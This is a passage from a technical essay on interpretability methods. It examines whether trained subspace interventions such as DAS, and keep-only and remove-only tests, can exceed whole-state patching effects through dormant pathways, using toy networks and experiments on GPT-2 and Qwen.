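Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Inputs naturally cause variation in directions that have no effect on later layers, so a direction that accurately represents a variable may well have a component with no effect, which they regard as ordinary geometry.

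They show that the split test rejects even the third unit of the toy network, (0, 0, 1). This unit splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Swapping using only the second part produces 20% of the original effect, raising the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, restores the whole effect and raises the output to 5, contrary to Wu and colleagues' statement that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the mixed direction also passes the rescaled test, because the toy output reads only one line, (0, 2, 1), so every direction's read part lies on that line. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit does. The split test therefore can't identify the right direction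 in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the matrix reads 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large percentage reduction in preference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but the reduction in this experiment was not trivial. GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.3, so a reduction of 46.7% lowers the odds of the right name roughly fivefold. Makelov and colleagues note that several heads share this job, so one component could matter without changing many answers by itself.

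Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. To study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. This training may only find a direction that produces one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

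Part of the disagreement is about which units of a network are real. If we rotate the toy network's hidden space, the mixed direction takes the place of the third unit, and two other directions become disconnected and dormant. The rotated network computes the same function, so we can't use its behaviour to decide which description is correct. We could also say that the first two units contain two signals that normally cancel. Swapping the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0) changes the output by −4, which offsets the +4 from the mixed direction.

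Makelov and colleagues accept that GPT-2's feed-forward part could contain cancelling signals like these, but consider it unlikely because near-perfect cancellation would have to be common and such directions appear even with random weights. The result for the whole state is the best evidence on whether the model normally relies on this layer. It doesn't depend on the split or on whether we call the effect an "illusion", and it suggests that the layer contributes almost nothing.

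### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz use *whole-state patching*, which swaps the entire state at a given location, as a reference for every direction trained at that location. It involves no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective. In GPT-2's residual stream, the trained direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, while whole-state patching reduced it by only 123.6%, although the whole state includes that direction.

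Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the output score per unit of change in each coordinate. If the score responds approximately linearly, adding a vector to the state changes the score by the dot product of w with that vector. Swapping the whole state adds Δ, while swapping a direction d adds only (d·Δ)d. The two effects are

$$\text{whole: } w\cdot\Delta \qquad\qquad \text{direction } d\text{: } (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

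For a complete set of orthogonal directions, the added vectors sum to Δ, so their effects sum to the effect of the whole:

$$\sum_j (w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta$$

A part therefore has more effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts have a negative total effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. The most effective single direction is (0.92, 0.38), which lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees to each. Swapping along it adds (0.854, 0.354) to the state, for an effect of about 1.207. The rest of Δ is (0.146, −0.354), which has an effect of about −0.207.

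The two inputs have the same second coordinate. The trained part moves that coordinate by 0.354, and the remainder moves it back by the same amount. The extra effect of 0.207 therefore comes from a change that the inputs never cause.

Now suppose the gradient is (0, 1), so the score depends only on the second coordinate. Swapping the whole state has no effect, since the inputs differ only in the first. But swapping only the component along (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes, adds (0.5, 0.5) and changes the score by 0.5. Swapping the remainder adds (0.5, −0.5) and changes the score by −0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, with a disconnected first coordinate and a dormant second one.

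When the whole has a positive effect, the largest possible effect of one direction depends only on the angle θ between w and Δ:

$$\frac{\text{best direction}}{\text{whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 1.21 at 45 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. In a state with d dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/d of the effect of the whole state. A trained direction can therefore have a far larger effect than a random one even if the model does not use it as a variable.

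Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state does not reliably show whether the direction relies on a dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, the mixed direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison would miss the problem. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole state. Whole-state patching measures how large an effect the model produces at a location, but not whether a direction represents the intended variable.

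### How often trained directions exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks, including grammatical agreement, sentiment and factual recall, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first examined the last state before the output. Only the final normalisation and unembedding follow it, so swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input.

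Single directions were trained with DAS and cross-entropy, a standard loss that rewards a higher probability for the target answer. These directions had significantly more effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole state. This is consistent with the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the state, which was 79.7 degrees in tasks with two possible answers.

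The excess persisted on factual prompts that were absent from training, where trained directions exceeded the whole in 223 of the 224 cases where the theory allowed it. A held-out test can detect a direction that works only for particular examples, but the excess comes from a shift that training and test examples share. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences.

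Inside the network, they compared the two kinds of swap at 18,221 locations in six models of up to about a billion parameters. The trained direction had significantly more effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, swapping the trained direction changed the output even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. The median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, and nine in ten were below 43%.

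In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged whether a movie review was positive. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, swapping the whole state had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while swapping the trained direction had 86%. When the researchers froze all later attention patterns at their original values, the trained direction's effect also fell to 9%. Swapping the trained direction had worked mainly by making the final position attend more to that word, which swapping the whole state did not do. Freezing attention removed 75% of the trained directions' total effect across the 4,300 locations, while swapping the whole state kept 90% of its effect across all locations.

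### Changing only the training objective

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the model gives the target answer a probability of 1, and the model rarely gives it a probability that high when run on the other input itself. The loss therefore keeps falling as the direction's effect grows beyond that of the whole state.

To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalises effects either larger or smaller than that of replacing the input. At the last state, the trained directions typically had an effect within 3.0% of that target. The network, data and starting directions were unchanged, so the original objective caused most of the excess.

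The training target has to match what the location carries, because one location inside the network usually carries only part of the difference between two inputs. When the researchers trained directions using a squared error aimed at the full effect, the directions still had a larger effect than the whole state at that location. The excess was almost as large as with cross-entropy. When they aimed the squared error at the effect of the whole state at that location, the trained directions had close to that effect.

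An untrained direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state. Inside the network, two untrained directions, the difference of class means and the average gradient, had 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of the whole state. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. So the network determines the range of possible effects, and an objective that rewards large effects selects a direction near the top of that range.

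In CausalGym, which ranks methods for locating features, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to excess effect rather than to DAS finding better locations. They recommend reporting each trained effect as a ratio to the whole-state effect at the same location, with a confidence interval. If patching the whole state has no effect there, the trained effect is not evidence that the model uses that location.

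### Subspaces trained on keep-only

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied interchange and warn that their numbers don't carry over to deletion. None of these studies tests whether training can produce the same kind of effect in keep-only and remove-only experiments. The algebra suggests that it can, because keep-only is an interchange from the intact state into the reference point, with Δ = h − μ. But keep-only usually changes a state so much that a linear approximation may be poor.

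The three-unit network shows what could go wrong. Suppose the input is 4, so the state is (4, 0, 4), and the reference point is zero:

| Subspace | State after keep-only | Output | State after remove-only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (0, 0, 4) | 4 | (4, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Mixed direction | (2, 2, 0) | 4 | (2, −2, 4) | 0 |

The mixed direction passes both tests perfectly, even though it relies on a unit that is always 0 in normal use. Remove-only can't reveal this problem because the network is linear, so the two recovered shares always sum to 1.

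The result can differ in a nonlinear network. Suppose negative values of the second unit don't affect the output, which is now 2 × max(0, h₂) + h₃. For positive inputs, the network still copies its input. Keeping only the mixed direction still gives 4, but removing it now also gives 4, because the second unit's value of −2 no longer affects the output. Removing the third unit still gives 0. Here remove-only correctly shows that the network doesn't need the mixed direction.

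Researchers who train a subspace on keep-only should therefore also test it with remove-only, but they should not automatically count the two results as independent evidence. Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace passed both tests almost perfectly, but a linear readout would produce the same pattern, so the remove-only result may be less surprising than it looks. It didn't have to follow from the keep-only result, though, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and the keep-only edit is very large.

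Their objective avoids one problem with DAS because it rewards matching the intact model's probabilities, not exceeding them. However, the mixed direction in the toy network also matches the intact output exactly, so training a subspace to match that output doesn't guarantee that it uses the normal route.

The logic subspace works on new sentence patterns and nonsense words, so it probably isn't overfit to particular sentences. But GPT-2's feed-forward direction passed a similar test, so success on held-out inputs can't rule out a dormant pathway.

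### Equally trained controls

The missing comparison is with a control subspace that has the same rank and is trained with the same objective, data and number of steps. The only difference should be that the control's success would not be evidence for the hypothesis. For example, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in a layer with random weights.

CausalGym uses a control task with arbitrary labels and subtracts each method's score on this task from its score on the real one. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that, after this subtraction, DAS typically beats whole-state patching only in the two smallest of nine models. Much of DAS's advantage in raw scores therefore comes from its ability to produce whatever output the training rewards.

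To check the logic subspace result, researchers could train a rank-2 subspace to make Qwen3-8B answer by an unrelated rule, such as whether the first noun in the prompt begins with a vowel, and then keep only that subspace on new prompts. If the model followed the rule, this would show that training can create a behaviour that the intact model doesn't show, and the original keep-only result would be much weaker evidence. If the model didn't follow the rule, the original result would be harder to attribute to training alone.

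The existing experiments include a partial control of this kind. Kean and Boix-Adsera needed a higher rank in early layers, so training two dimensions was not enough to preserve the behaviour at every layer. But the model may not have computed a verdict yet in those early layers, so a dormant pathway may have had no signal to use. A control at layer 22 would be more informative.

Steele and colleagues trained a direction in Qwen2.5-3B to control which of two stated colours the model reports. On held-out items, swapping it produced the intended colour 88.3% of the time, compared with 58.3% for both a random direction and an untrained difference of means. Only the trained direction came from a search for large effects, so comparing it with untrained controls can't show whether its higher rate reflects the model's mechanism or the search.

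Transfer between kinds of context is better evidence. In three models, subspaces trained on one kind, such as hypotheticals, produced the intended answer in 79–92% of cases for other kinds, such as beliefs and past events, compared with 28–38% for random subspaces of the same rank. The trained subspaces are therefore unlikely to rely on a mechanism specific to one kind of sentence, but they could still be using a dormant pathway common to all of them. Comparing them with whole-state patching and with an equally trained control would help test that possibility.

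### Subspaces trained for removal

The same concern applies when researchers train a subspace so that deleting it suppresses a behaviour. In the example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), if the reference point is (0, 0) and the intact state is (1, 0), both score 0, so the model doesn't use the difference between them. But removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the intact state leaves (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the score by 0.5. The deletion has an effect because it pushes the second coordinate to a value it never normally takes.

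The closest experimental evidence comes from editing facts. ROME is a method that changes a model's stored fact by making a small edit to the weights of one feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues approximated its edits in GPT-2 XL by changing the layer's hidden numbers instead, with the formula

$$h \;\to\; h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

This edit is remove-only with a zero reference, except that v need not have length 1, so it can subtract more or less than the actual component. In layers 20 to 35, it closely matched ROME. Without the part of v that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the edit almost completely stopped working, and every score fell below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact.

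The edits therefore relied on a part of v that has no effect of its own on the output. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't appear to store it. Such an edit is acceptable if the goal is only to change the model's answer, but its success doesn't show where the fact was stored. A subspace trained for removal needs the same checks as one trained for keep-only. Researchers should test it on new inputs and with the opposite intervention, and compare it with a subspace trained equally hard to suppress the behaviour at a location the model doesn't use for that behaviour.
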